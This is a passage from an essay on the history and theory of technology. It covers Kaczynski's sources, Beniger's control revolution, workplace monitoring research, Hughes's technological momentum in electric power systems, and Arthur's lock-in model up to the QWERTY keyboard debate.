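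Kaczynski's manifesto took most of its ideas from other writers. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, the political theorist Fleming (2024) examined copies of the journals, drafts and notes that the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin, along with his letters from prison. Fleming concluded that the critique of technology came mainly from Ellul, whose books on technology, propaganda and revolution Kaczynski had read before writing the manifesto. Other ideas came from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski had not yet read Mumford when he wrote it. The manifesto's agreement with Ellul is therefore not independent support for Ellul's claims.

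FC claims that the system "has to regulate human behavior closely in order to function". In FC's account, workers must do as they are told or production would descend into chaos, officials must apply rigid rules, and adults push children into science and mathematics because the system needs engineers. FC thinks this is true under both capitalism and socialism, and expects psychological methods to increasingly replace formal rules by making people want what the system requires.

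He was right that large-scale production leaves most people with little influence over decisions that affect them. If a million people vote on something, each has on average a millionth of the say. But he supported his main claim badly. One of his reasons for rigid rules is that officials who used their own judgment would face accusations of unfairness. That is a moral reason, and such rules protect applicants from an official's whims. He also mocked a company that let each employee assemble a whole catalogue instead of one section. But the company could evidently organise the work either way, so the technology did not dictate the narrower job.

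Kaczynski, writing as FC, explained the benefits of modern life by arguing that the system feeds people because it could not function if they starved. By this reasoning, no benefit could count against his thesis. Moen (2018) concludes in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski's wider case against industrial society also rests on highly implausible philosophical premises.

### Faster industry and the crisis of control

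The sociologist James Beniger (1986) gave the argument a better historical foundation in *The Control Revolution*. Before steam power, goods moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship, and merchants could manage them by letter. Steam sped up production and transport until the people and paperwork coordinating them could no longer keep up, which Beniger called a crisis of control.

Beniger found this loss of control first on the railways. In 1841 two trains of the Western Railroad collided in Massachusetts, killing two people, and the company responded with fixed timetables, regular reports and a clear chain of command. Later, wholesalers struggled to track shipments and factories struggled to coordinate faster machines. By the 1880s some producers could make more than they could easily sell. The miller Henry Crowell had more oatmeal than Americans wanted, because many thought of oats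 as horse feed, so he advertised packaged oats across the country as a breakfast food. In Beniger's account, the telegraph, the standard form, the punched card and eventually the computer helped to restore control.

Much of this control was over things. A clerk can use a waybill to find a crate whether or not the crate's owner is disciplined. Even when organisations dealt with people, they often coped by ignoring most of their differences, as when every applicant answers the same few questions on a standard form.

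The railway's need for coordination was different from the oatmeal mill's need for customers, though. Trains can collide no matter who owns them, so any railway must coordinate its crews. Crowell could have made less oatmeal, but he needed more customers because he wanted a return on his mill. His advertising is closer to what Winner called reverse adaptation than to collision avoidance. Beniger shows that faster industry created problems of coordination, but the solutions also depended on what owners wanted.

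### Factory clocks and railway time

In *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), the English historian E. P. Thompson described how factory owners taught people to work by the clock. People who controlled their own work tended to alternate hard labour with idleness. Many weavers and other craftsmen kept "Saint Monday" as a day off and worked long hours later in the week. Employers used bells, fines and time-sheets against these habits, while preachers and schoolmasters taught that wasting time was a sin.

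A cotton mill had a good technical reason for fixed hours. One engine drove many machines through shafts and belts, so it made sense for everyone to start together. But some of Thompson's evidence comes from places with no such engine. Around 1700, the rules of the Crowley ironworks in north-east England required a monitor to record workers' time to the minute and deduct any they spent drinking, smoking, singing or reading the news. Thompson also quoted a man who had worked in the Dundee mills as a boy and remembered managers putting the clocks forward in the morning and back at night. Changing the clocks served no technical purpose, but it got the owner unpaid work.

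In *Factory Discipline* (1994), the economic historian Gregory Clark thought owners imposed discipline mainly to get more effort from workers, rather than to coordinate them. He also argued, more controversially, that workers in effect hired employers to make them work harder, because they wanted higher earnings but lacked the self-control to earn more on their own. If Clark is right, factory discipline was something like Mumford's bribe, though on fairer terms than Thompson thought. In either case, the machinery explains only part of the discipline.

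The case is stronger for railways, because crews on a single track had to agree on the time. In 1853 two trains collided head-on at Valley Falls, Rhode Island, after a conductor relied on a slow watch, and more than a dozen people died. But each company could give its own crews a common time, and by the early 1880s American railways were using about fifty such times while the towns along the line kept their own. On 18 November 1883 the companies replaced their various times with a few standard zones. Many towns reset their clocks to match. Some refused for years, but the trains still ran. Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918.

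According to the historian Ian Bartky's *The Adoption of Standard Time* (1989), scientists who needed to compare observations from distant places pressed for uniform time before most railway managers saw much need for it. So the railways needed synchronised crews but did not need whole towns to live by railway time. Townspeople had their own reason to switch, since one clock was easier to use than two.

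### Who had to give way in the street

Cars created a sharper conflict, because the behaviour of many people who had never chosen to drive also mattered. In *Fighting Traffic*, the American historian Peter Norton (2008) described city streets before the 1920s as places where people walked, children played and pedlars sold goods. Custom and the courts generally gave pedestrians as much right to the street as anyone else. As cars killed thousands of pedestrians, many of them children, newspapers and parents usually blamed the drivers.

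In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a rule requiring every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it. Norton argues that the scare helped unite motoring interests across the country. A manufacturers' association offered newspapers a free service that turned accident reports into articles, which tended to blame pedestrians. Campaigners also spread the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an ignorant country person. In 1925, with strong support from local motoring interests, Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that restricted where people could cross the street, and other cities copied it.

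The argument from predictability is correct up to a point, because fast cars and people on foot cannot safely share the same space without rules. But the need for rules does not determine whose behaviour has to become predictable. The Cincinnati rule would have restrained drivers, while the Los Angeles rule restrained walkers. Political power did much to decide which group would be restrained.

Later experience supports the view that car traffic does not depend on making jaywalking an offence, though the offence may have made driving quicker and prevented some accidents. People in Britain can legally cross most roads wherever they like, and Britain has a much lower rate of road deaths than the United States. In New York City, traffic kept moving after the city stopped treating jaywalking as an offence in 2024.

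### Machine tools and the machinist's skill

In *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble (1984) looked for a case in which managers could choose between a technology that relied on workers' skill and one that reduced the workers' control, and found one in American machine shops after the Second World War. Engineers wanted to automate lathes and milling machines, which skilled machinists guided by hand. One method was record-playback, in which a machinist cut the first part while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and the tape then guided the machine to make copies. The alternative was numerical control, in which a programmer in an office worked out the cutting path from drawings and put the instructions on tape.

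General Electric and other firms built record-playback systems in the 1940s, but industry adopted numerical control instead. Noble thought managers preferred it partly because it promised to move decisions from the shop floor to the office. Machinists could set their own pace, managers suspected them of holding back output, and there had been a wave of strikes in 1946. The US Air Force paid for much of the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later bought machines for its contractors, so many firms did not pay the full cost of choosing it.

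Noble's account faces a serious technical objection. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complex curved surfaces, and a machinist could not record movements that he was unable to make accurately. Numerical control also let programmers store and revise a design without anyone cutting a new first part. These advantages probably justified numerical control for aircraft. They are less persuasive for the many small shops that made simpler parts. Record-playback might have been cheaper there, but it never got a comparable trial.

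Numerical control still required judgment. Tools wore out, castings varied and programmers made mistakes, so an operator who simply let the tape run could turn expensive metal into scrap. General Electric experimented with giving operators more responsibility at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, then ended the experiment in the 1970s. Noble attributed the decision to managers' fear of losing authority.

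Comparing countries gives better evidence than examining one company's motives. *Computerised machine tools, manpower consequences and skill utilisation* (Hartmann, Nicholas, Sorge and Warner, 1983) compared British and West German firms that used similar computer-controlled machines. The German firms more often let skilled machinists program the machines, while the British firms more often gave programming to a separate department. The machines therefore allowed both arrangements, and training and management traditions helped determine which one a firm used.

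### Does electronic monitoring improve work?

Employers can now record keystrokes, calls, locations and finished tasks far more cheaply than Crowley's monitor could record hours. If modern work needs close control, people should on average work better when employers watch them this way. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 independent samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress, whatever form the monitoring takes. A 2020 version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

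A separate team, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), reached much the same result in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, which used 70 samples and 233 effect sizes. The correlation was −0.01 between monitoring and performance and 0.11 between monitoring and stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Monitored employees were also slightly less satisfied and slightly more likely to behave in ways that harm the employer, such as wasting time. The two analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two new experiments would be.

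The near-zero average was somewhat surprising, because earlier psychological research had suggested that monitoring harms well-being but improves performance, as Siegel noted in his dissertation. Such an average can also hide jobs where monitoring works. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, found that a shorter gap between assessments was associated with better call quality. Call-centre work consists of short, similar tasks that a supervisor can score, so it is where one would most expect monitoring to help. A later paper by Siegel, König and Jörg, *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, examined whether employees' well-being depends on having a say in the monitoring and on whether they think its purpose is to develop or to control them.

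If monitoring usually does not improve performance, technical necessity is a poor explanation for its spread. Managers may wrongly believe that it works, want evidence for dismissing people, or use it because the software is cheap. But average performance is not the right measure for every system. A railway records its drivers' speeds to prevent rare disasters rather than to improve the average journey, and studies of ordinary office work would not detect that benefit.

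American trucking offers a test closer to that case. From December 2017 the federal government required most long-distance drivers to log their hours with an electronic device, because tired drivers cause crashes and many drivers had falsified their paper logs. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers broke the limits on hours less often afterwards, especially in small firms. But the number of accidents did not fall, and inspectors recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, among drivers for small firms. Drivers who could no longer work past the limits probably tried to cover the same distance in less time.

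## How electric power systems gained and lost momentum

Power companies cannot store electricity cheaply, so they depend on their customers' habits as well as their staff's discipline. When residents come home on a December evening and switch on the lights, the generators have to supply the extra electricity at once. The American historian Thomas Hughes studied this industry in *Networks of Power* (1983), which covers electrification in the United States, Germany and Britain from 1880 to 1930. He asked how small stations that lit a few city blocks grew into regional networks that even governments found hard to redirect. He developed his answer in two essays, "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems" (1987) and "Technological Momentum" (1994).

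Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counted regulators, investment banks, engineering departments and public opinion as parts of a power system, along with turbines and high-voltage lines. The people he called system builders work on all of these at once. Samuel Insull, formerly Thomas Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago utility in 1892. He and his engineers installed steam turbines so large that one station could supply far more than its own district, and he used his political influence to enlarge the area where the company could operate.

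### Phases of growth and the reverse salient

Hughes divided the history of a system into invention, development, innovation (bringing the product to market), transfer to other places, growth, competition and consolidation. These phases overlap, and different people tend to lead in each. Inventors such as Edison solve the early technical problems, managers such as Insull organise growth, and financiers raise the money for regional networks. A maturing system acquires a style that reflects its surroundings. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes gave the example of European cars, which were small in the 1950s because petrol was expensive and owners paid tax on engine size.

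As a system grows, some components fall behind and hold back the rest. Hughes called such a component a reverse salient, after a bulge in the front line at the battle of Verdun. He thought the word "bottleneck" was too rigid, because a technology advances unevenly along a whole front. The short life of Edison's lamp filaments was a reverse salient, and he could not develop the rest of his lighting system until he had dealt with it.

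Improving one component often creates a problem in another. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors. The iron hulls and the motors disturbed the magnetic compass, and longer-range guns made the resulting errors more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded with the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. Spending on a naval arms race helped fund their work.

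Sometimes engineers cannot correct a reverse salient within the existing system. Edison's low-voltage direct current could economically serve customers only within about a mile of the station. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and wastes a hundredth as much heat. Transformers could raise and lower the voltage of alternating current cheaply, but engineers had no comparable device for direct current, so the solution was a rival system that used alternating current. But by the 1890s, companies could connect the two systems with converters and keep much of their old equipment.

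The idea explains where engineers direct their effort, but a component lags only in relation to what someone wants from the system. Early power stations, for example, produced a great deal of coal smoke. Utilities worked far less on reducing it than on improving fuel efficiency, because smoke did not hold back their sales.

### Why utilities wanted to change people's habits

Utility managers plotted demand over the day as a load curve, which typically had a peak in the early evening and a valley before dawn. The load factor is the average load divided by the peak load. A company must own enough equipment to meet the peak, but the amount of electricity it sells to pay for that equipment depends on the average load.

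Suppose a utility has a peak load of 100 MW and an average load of 30 MW, which gives a load factor of 30 per cent. Over the 8,760 hours of a year it sells 262,800 megawatt-hours. If interest and other fixed charges come to $10 million a year, they amount to about $38 per megawatt-hour. The company then finds customers who use electricity outside the busy hours, adding 20 MW to the average load without raising the peak, so it needs no new generators. The load factor rises to 50 per cent, annual sales reach 438,000 megawatt-hours, and the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls by 40 per cent, to about $23.

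The saving depends on when people use the extra electricity. If the new customers had followed the same daily pattern as the old ones, the peak would have risen to about 167 MW, and the company would have needed two-thirds more plant. A utility therefore had good reason to sell night-time electricity below its average cost, as long as the price covered the fuel and part of the fixed charges.

Insull acted on this reasoning. He offered low rates to chemical plants, which could run all night with few workers, and in 1909 he opened an "Electric Shop" in Chicago to display domestic appliances and industrial motors. His salesmen promoted irons, fans and vacuum cleaners. *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of Hughes's *American Genesis*, describes this policy as "social manipulation" but notes that American consumers seemed pleased with the gadgets. Hughes also thought that people who attributed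 the growth of utilities to greed alone had missed the value of diversity, since a larger territory is more likely to contain customers who need power at different hours. But the two explanations are compatible, because a better load factor also raises profits.

The calculation gives a precise motive for the advertising that Winner described as reverse adaptation, but the advertising may not work as planned. After the Second World War, air conditioners created a new peak in demand on hot summer days, the opposite of what load managers wanted.

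Households also had to be willing to use more electricity. *Killing Complaints with Courtesy* (2024), a study of American utilities before 1938, disputes that city grids were bound to grow once companies had built them. Many early stations went bankrupt. In the 1920s the average household used only about 450 kilowatt-hours a year, little more than its lighting required, and one industry leader considered any customer who used less than 400 unprofitable. Customers complained about bills, meters and dim lamps, so companies retrained their staff and ran advertisements inviting complaints. One California company had an employee search the newspapers for reports of customers' parties so that he could explain their high bills. The load factor gave managers a reason to want more consumption, but customers' habits changed only after years of selling, repairs and price cuts.

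### Chicago, Berlin and London

Hughes compared three large industrial cities that had access to much the same equipment before the First World War. Their power systems differed, which suggests that engineering alone did not determine the form they took. In Chicago, Insull bought up about twenty competitors and supplied the city from a few large stations at low prices. London had 65 utilities, about 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system, with ten different frequencies. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity at home and another at the office. London's system had a low load factor and high costs.

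Hughes found nothing in British science, training or equipment that could explain the difference. British engineers blamed Parliament, whose regulation of electricity supply since 1882 had kept companies within local boundaries, many "of medieval ecclesiastical origin". The 1882 law also let local authorities buy out a company after 21 years, which discouraged long-term investment until Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Local governments valued their authority and could not easily regulate a company with its power station in one district and its customers in another.

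Berlin compromised by letting a private company supply most of the city and use its streets in return for a share of the revenue and the right to buy the business. The city bought it in 1915. Tulane Law School's *What’s Old Is New Again* describes this as a bargain between capital, industry and democratically elected leaders, although Prussian voting rules gave rich taxpayers much more weight than poor ones. The Berlin utility concentrated on factories and transport and showed less interest in poorer households than Insull did.

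The comparison is strong evidence that politics shaped these systems, although Hughes's chapter titles obscure its role in Chicago. He called Chicago a case of the "dominance of technology" and London one of the "primacy of politics", but Insull's success was also political, because he needed a wider franchise and state regulation. Illinois politicians approved the kind of system he wanted, while Parliament protected local governments from it.

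It is less clear how long politics can keep such systems apart. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid, and the government had asked Insull to lead the planning. Britain thus adopted large interconnected stations about a generation after Chicago, but under a public board instead of private holding companies. A determinist can cite the similar engineering, though a critic can reply that the difference in ownership lasted. Londoners paid high prices for decades because of the delay, but when Hughes calls London backward, he assumes that cheap electricity mattered more than local control.

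### When society has the upper hand

Hughes defined momentum as a mass of machines, organisations and attitudes that tends to keep growing in the same direction. Part of the mass is sunk capital, money that owners cannot recover by closing a plant. Owners prefer "conservative" inventions that improve what they already have to "radical" ones that would replace it. Technical standards have a similar effect, because changing the supply frequency means altering or replacing the motors and clocks that depend on it.

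Engineers' training and government regulation added to the power system's momentum. America had 45,000 engineers in 1900 and 230,000 in 1930, and a growing share worked for large corporations whose methods they had learned. In 1898 Insull argued for government regulation of his own industry. Hirsh and Sovacool explain in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that regulation made utilities' income more secure, protected them from city takeovers and let them borrow more cheaply. State regulators had few resources and provided little real supervision. Banks, equipment makers, engineering schools and customers also benefited from expansion. In 2004 dollars, the price customers paid per kilowatt-hour fell from $5.44 in 1892 to about 10 cents by 1970.

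Unlike soft determinism, Hughes's theory includes a claim about time: social choices mostly shape a young system, while a mature one shapes society more than society shapes it. In the 1890s Chicago's politicians could have favoured a different arrangement, harming a few small firms. By the mid-1920s Insull's companies had about four million customers, 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, who all stood to lose if a reform went wrong. If Hughes was right, the same reform becomes harder as a system grows, even when the technology and public opinion of it stay the same.

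### The dam at Muscle Shoals

Hughes also used the term "momentum" for a single structure that outlived its purpose. During the First World War, the American government needed nitrates for explosives, so it built nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama. It also began a hydroelectric dam there, because one of the processes it chose used more than 6,800 kilowatt-hours per ton of ammonium nitrate, as much as fifteen ordinary households used in a year in the 1920s. According to the University of Houston, 18,000 workers came to the site, but the plants produced their first nitrates two weeks after the armistice and the dam was not ready until 1924.

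The government now owned a huge source of power that it no longer needed for war. Time put the cost of the project at $160 million and described a decade of debate between people who wanted the government to run it for farmers and people who wanted to sell or lease it. Henry Ford tried to buy it and gave up in 1924. Senator George Norris of Nebraska campaigned for public ownership, but President Hoover vetoed a bill for it in 1931, according to Muscle Shoals National Heritage Area's *Henry Ford envisioned Muscle Shoals as manufacturing center*. Franklin Roosevelt visited in January 1933 and found the place twice as large as he had imagined, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wilson Dam and Reservoir*. In May he signed the law that created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that used the dam as part of its work on electricity supply, flood control, fertiliser production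 and reforestation. In 1942 the TVA sold about 6 billion kilowatt-hours, more than 4 billion of them for war production.

In his 1994 essay, Hughes compared the dam to a magnetic field that attracted plans suited to it. The dam did make some plans cheaper than others, since the public had already paid for it and the river supplied the energy. But for years nobody could agree on how to use it, and it suited Ford's factories and Norris's public agency equally well. The nitrate plants were just as much a sunk cost, yet they stood virtually idle from 1926 to 1933. They had been designed for a narrow task, whereas electricity had many possible buyers. Hydroelectric power also remained useful, so Muscle Shoals is not a case of a system persisting despite a better alternative. The case supports the modest claim that a durable and adaptable structure gives people a reason to look for new uses.

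Trained people can have the same effect. Hughes first wrote about momentum in 1969, in an article on German chemists who had learned to make ammonia under high pressure. After the First World War they applied their skills to methanol and then to petrol from coal. By the early 1930s their employer, IG Farben, had invested so heavily in synthetic petrol that it needed a guaranteed market, and in December 1933 the Nazi government agreed to provide one. Hughes thought the investment helped draw the company towards the regime, although fear and ambition also gave its managers reasons to cooperate.

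### How American utilities lost momentum

For most of the twentieth century, American utilities benefited from a cycle in which bigger turbines cut the cost of electricity, lower prices encouraged people to use more, and higher demand justified still bigger turbines. Insull's company installed a 5 MW turbine in 1905 and a 208 MW unit in 1929, and by 1972 other utilities were buying 1,300 MW units. Consumption grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1973, doubling roughly every ten years.

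Historian of technology Richard Hirsh showed that this cycle began to fail before the oil crisis. By the 1960s the best steam plants turned about 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, but they broke down so often that managers went back to less efficient ones. Units larger than about 1,000 MW also had distorted turbine blades and furnace problems. Hirsh called this "technological stasis" and blamed managers and manufacturers as well as the hardware. Decades of success had led managers to expect that the next plant would be better. According to the synopsis of his 1989 book at Blackwell's, most of them did not recognise, or did not want to believe, how serious the technical problem was, and concentrated on finance and public relations.

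When fuel prices jumped in 1973, utilities had no technical gains left to offset them, so they raised electricity prices and customers used less. Hirsh (2013) reports in *Fifteen years later* that consumption fell in 1974 and again in 1982, and grew by only about 2 per cent a year between 1973 and 2012.

Slower growth in demand now left utilities with fewer sales than planned over which to spread their fixed costs. At 7 per cent a year, demand would have almost doubled in a decade, but at 2 per cent it rose by only 22 per cent. A utility that built for the faster rate would have had to recover about 60 per cent more fixed cost from each unit of electricity than it had planned, and the higher price would have reduced demand further. Utilities avoided some of this by cancelling plants, many of them nuclear. This also counts against a strong version of Winner's thesis, because years of promoting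 appliances did not stop customers from using less electricity when the price rose.

Political support then weakened. Regulators who had readily approved new plants began to demand energy efficiency. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, an obscure part of which required utilities to buy electricity from certain small producers. Many of these were factories that generated power and used the leftover steam in their own processes, which raised total efficiency to 50 per cent or more. Their plants often produced less than 100 MW, yet they could compete with the utilities on cost. This undermined the argument that only a large monopoly could supply electricity cheaply. By October 2000, 23 states had passed laws letting customers choose a supplier.

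California's market opened in 1998 and failed within three years. Wholesale prices soared in 2000, a flawed market design let traders such as Enron manipulate supply, and the state's largest utility declared bankruptcy in April 2001. The state ended customers' choice that September, and policy makers in seven other states put their plans on hold. Hirsh concluded in 2013 that utility managers had regained some influence but that no new consensus had replaced the old one. The wires, the alternating current and most large power stations remained in use throughout. The utilities lost rapid growth and much of their control over the industry, but the public still depended on electricity.

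### What can turn a mature system

Hughes thought people could change the direction of a mature system through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion", as Hirsh and Sovacool quote him. A contingency is an outside event such as the 1973 oil embargo, a catastrophe is a disaster that discredits the system, and conversion is a change in what people value. In the 1994 essay he suggested only something as large as the Great Depression could break the momentum of a big electricity holding company.

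The Depression ruined Insull. He had borrowed heavily from New York banks to keep control of his companies, and when share prices fell, the banks forced him out in 1932. Yet every gas and electric utility he had managed survived him. The crash destroyed a financial structure but did not change how Chicago got its electricity.

Hirsh's account includes two of Hughes's three causes, since the oil crisis was a contingency and the growing concern for efficiency and the environment was a conversion. But the trouble started inside the system, with a reverse salient that engineers could not correct, and Hughes's list does not include that cause. His older idea that such a problem can give rise to a rival system fits better. When engineers could not extend direct current, a rival system appeared, and when they could not improve large steam plants, smaller generators became competitive. Sovacool,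 Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, have since extended Hughes's scheme beyond maturity by adding the three phases in their title.

### Does momentum explain persistence?

Hughes gave no way to measure a power system's momentum in advance, as an observer can with a physical object by multiplying its mass by its velocity before a collision. If the only evidence that a system had great momentum is that it survived, then saying it survived because of its momentum just restates the fact. The metaphor may also be wrong. A commentary at The Society Pages points out that momentum implies movement, whereas what Hughes describes often leads to paralysis, and suggests that "legacy" or "lock-in" might be more accurate.

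*Momentum*, an essay by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, attributes the power industry's continued reliance on huge central generators to momentum, even as solar and other small-scale generation was "proving to be efficient". But utilities that found solar power more expensive than coal had a financial reason, apart from momentum, to keep their old plants. To show that momentum was responsible, Feenberg would have to compare the cost of starting fresh with each technology and find that past commitments changed the decision.

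Hughes's defenders can reply that momentum is shorthand for separate causes, such as unpaid bonds, specialised skills and favourable laws. Hirsh similarly traces the "appearance" of momentum to stakeholders' actions, their investments and the culture of the industry. The reply works only if we can use those causes to make predictions. After 1973, for example, utilities with new plants and large debts should have changed course more slowly than similar utilities with old plants that were nearly paid off. In London, districts with newer equipment should have resisted the national grid's standard frequency for longer. If the age of the plant and the size of the debt made no difference, sunk capital was not the source of the resistance. Hughes compared whole cities, which differed in too many ways for him to isolate any one cause. Economists have since built formal models of one possible source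 of momentum, increasing returns, in which each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next.

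## How early adoption locks a technology in

Increasing returns can arise because makers improve a machine as users report its faults, repairers and teachers specialise in the common model, and users often want equipment that works with other people's. The economic historian Douglas Puffert points out in *Path Dependence*, for example, that a railway gains more from a track gauge if connecting railways use the same one. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads because suitable dam sites become scarcer.

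Economists had long known that increasing returns make it hard to predict who will win a market. Alfred Marshall thought the market would go to "whichever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) treated the good start as a matter of chance and worked out the consequences. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote the paper, getting it published took six years and 14 rewrites. It appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

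### Arthur's model

Suppose people replace worn-out equipment one at a time, in random order. Each must choose technology A or B and then keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A person's payoff from a technology is a fixed value, which depends on their taste or circumstances, plus r times the number of people who have already adopted it. In this example, the fixed value is 10 for the technology a person naturally prefers and 8 for the other, and r is 0.5.

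| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |
| Person who prefers B | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |

To find when someone switches, call the fixed value of the favourite a and that of the rival b. If F people have adopted the favourite and N have adopted the rival, the person chooses the rival when

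b + rN > a + rF.

Rearranging gives r(N − F) > a − b, and dividing by r gives

N − F > (a − b) / r.

So people abandon their favourite when the rival's lead exceeds the difference in fixed values divided by r. Here the threshold is (10 − 8) / 0.5 = 4. At a lead of exactly 4 the payoffs are equal, and we can assume the person keeps the favourite, so they switch at a lead of 5.

Until one technology leads by 5, everyone picks their own favourite, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once A leads by 5, people who prefer B choose A as well, so A's lead can only grow and the market is locked in. In a fair game, the average number of tosses needed to reach one of two limits is the product of their distances from the start, so lock-in takes 5 × 5 = 25 adopters on average. It can happen after only five, because one time in 16 the first five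 arrivals all prefer the same technology. Weaker returns delay lock-in. If r were 0.1, the market would lock in at a lead of 21, after 441 adopters on average.

Each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If the first three arrivals happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 80 per cent, even though the technologies and people's tastes have not changed. A technology is also more likely to win, though not certain to, if its supporters prefer it more strongly. If people who prefer A valued B at only 6, for example, they would keep choosing A until B led by 9, and A would win 9 times in 14.

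Lock-in also becomes more expensive to reverse as A's lead grows. When A leads by 5, a person who prefers B gains only half a unit by choosing A, so a small subsidy for B would change the decision. When A leads by 105, the gain is 50.5 units. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in.

With constant returns, r is zero and nobody switches. The lead still fluctuates, but it grows much more slowly than the total number of adopters. After 10,000 people have chosen, A's share will usually be within one percentage point of half, whoever chose first.

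With diminishing returns, r is negative, and people stop choosing their favourite when it gets too far ahead. If r is −0.5, people who prefer A start choosing B once A leads by 5, which reduces the lead to 4. Neither technology can lead by more than 5, so the market again approaches an even split. Arthur also noted that increasing returns need not produce a single winner if they level off. In the example, if the benefit from earlier adopters could never exceed 1.5 units, it could not outweigh a difference of 2 in fixed values, and each technology would keep its supporters.

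### What the model implies for determinism

Arthur's result counts against the idea that technology follows a fixed course. Someone who knew every payoff and preference in his example could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Heilbroner's single avenue of advance requires the next step to be determined beforehand, but in Arthur's example it depends on the order in which people happen to arrive.

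Arthur thought the petrol car might be a real example of lock-in. Petrol, steam and electric motors were competing in the 1890s, and petrol gained its lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. A 1970 study for NASA concluded that a steam engine could be designed to weigh about the same as a conventional engine and cost no more to fuel. But a design study is weak evidence of how steam cars would have turned out after a century of development. The choice of which side of the road to drive on is a clearer example. The British drive on the left and the French on the right, and neither rule is technically better, but each driver has an overwhelming reason to do what the other drivers around them do.

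The same example shows that lock-in need not be permanent. No Swedish driver could sensibly have switched to the right alone, but in 1967 the government switched everyone on the same morning. Lock-in, like Hughes's momentum, is a process in which a technology becomes harder to change over time. Arthur explains the cause more exactly than Hughes does, so we can tell what kind of action could reverse it.

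The model can explain why petrol cars beat steam cars, but not why so many people came to own a car, because Arthur took the adoption of new technology for granted. He assumed that nobody can do without working equipment, so each person must choose A or B. The number of adopters grows because he adds a new one at each step, and it would grow just as fast with diminishing returns.

Lock-in also does not mean that the worse technology won. In the worked example, half the later adopters use their second choice whether A or B wins. The winner only determines which half, so the two outcomes are equally good overall.

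Arthur used another example to show how a worse technology could win. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster as people adopt it. Everyone chooses A because each person compares only the current payoffs. If enough people adopt, however, the total payoff is higher with B, even though its first users get less than they would have from A.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that someone could profit by preventing this mistake. A company that owned B could pay the first users to choose B and recover the cost from later ones. They calculated that with 100 adopters, the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 units to attract users, while the owner of B could spend up to 2,090 and outbid it. Arthur had excluded this by assuming that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody could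 manipulate their prices. The objection is a good one for patented products with rich owners, but it is weaker where nobody owns the technology or where most of the benefit would come after the patent had expired.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example is the standard typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to illustrate path dependence, the idea that remote and even accidental events can have an important influence on the outcome. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine through trial and error because the metal bars that carried the letters tended to clash and jam. Remington began making the machine in 1873, and the company's mechanics put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could peck out the name quickly.

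In the early 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers soon built typewriters without the bars that jammed, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. The technical reason for QWERTY was disappearing, yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these new machines began to offer QWERTY too.

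David attributed QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which was developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. He identified three conditions for it. First, a typist's skill was useful only on a matching keyboard. Second, as more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy it. Third, typists could not easily retrain, whereas manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

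David believed that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a different layout in the 1930s. David reported that US Navy experiments had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak layout. In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason, they described finding the Navy's report on a typing experiment at an organisation called Dvorak International. In the experiment, 14 typists learned the Dvorak layout and, after 83 hours of practice, typed 75 per cent faster, up from 32 words a minute to 56. Another 18 typists got extra training on QWERTY and became 28 per cent faster.

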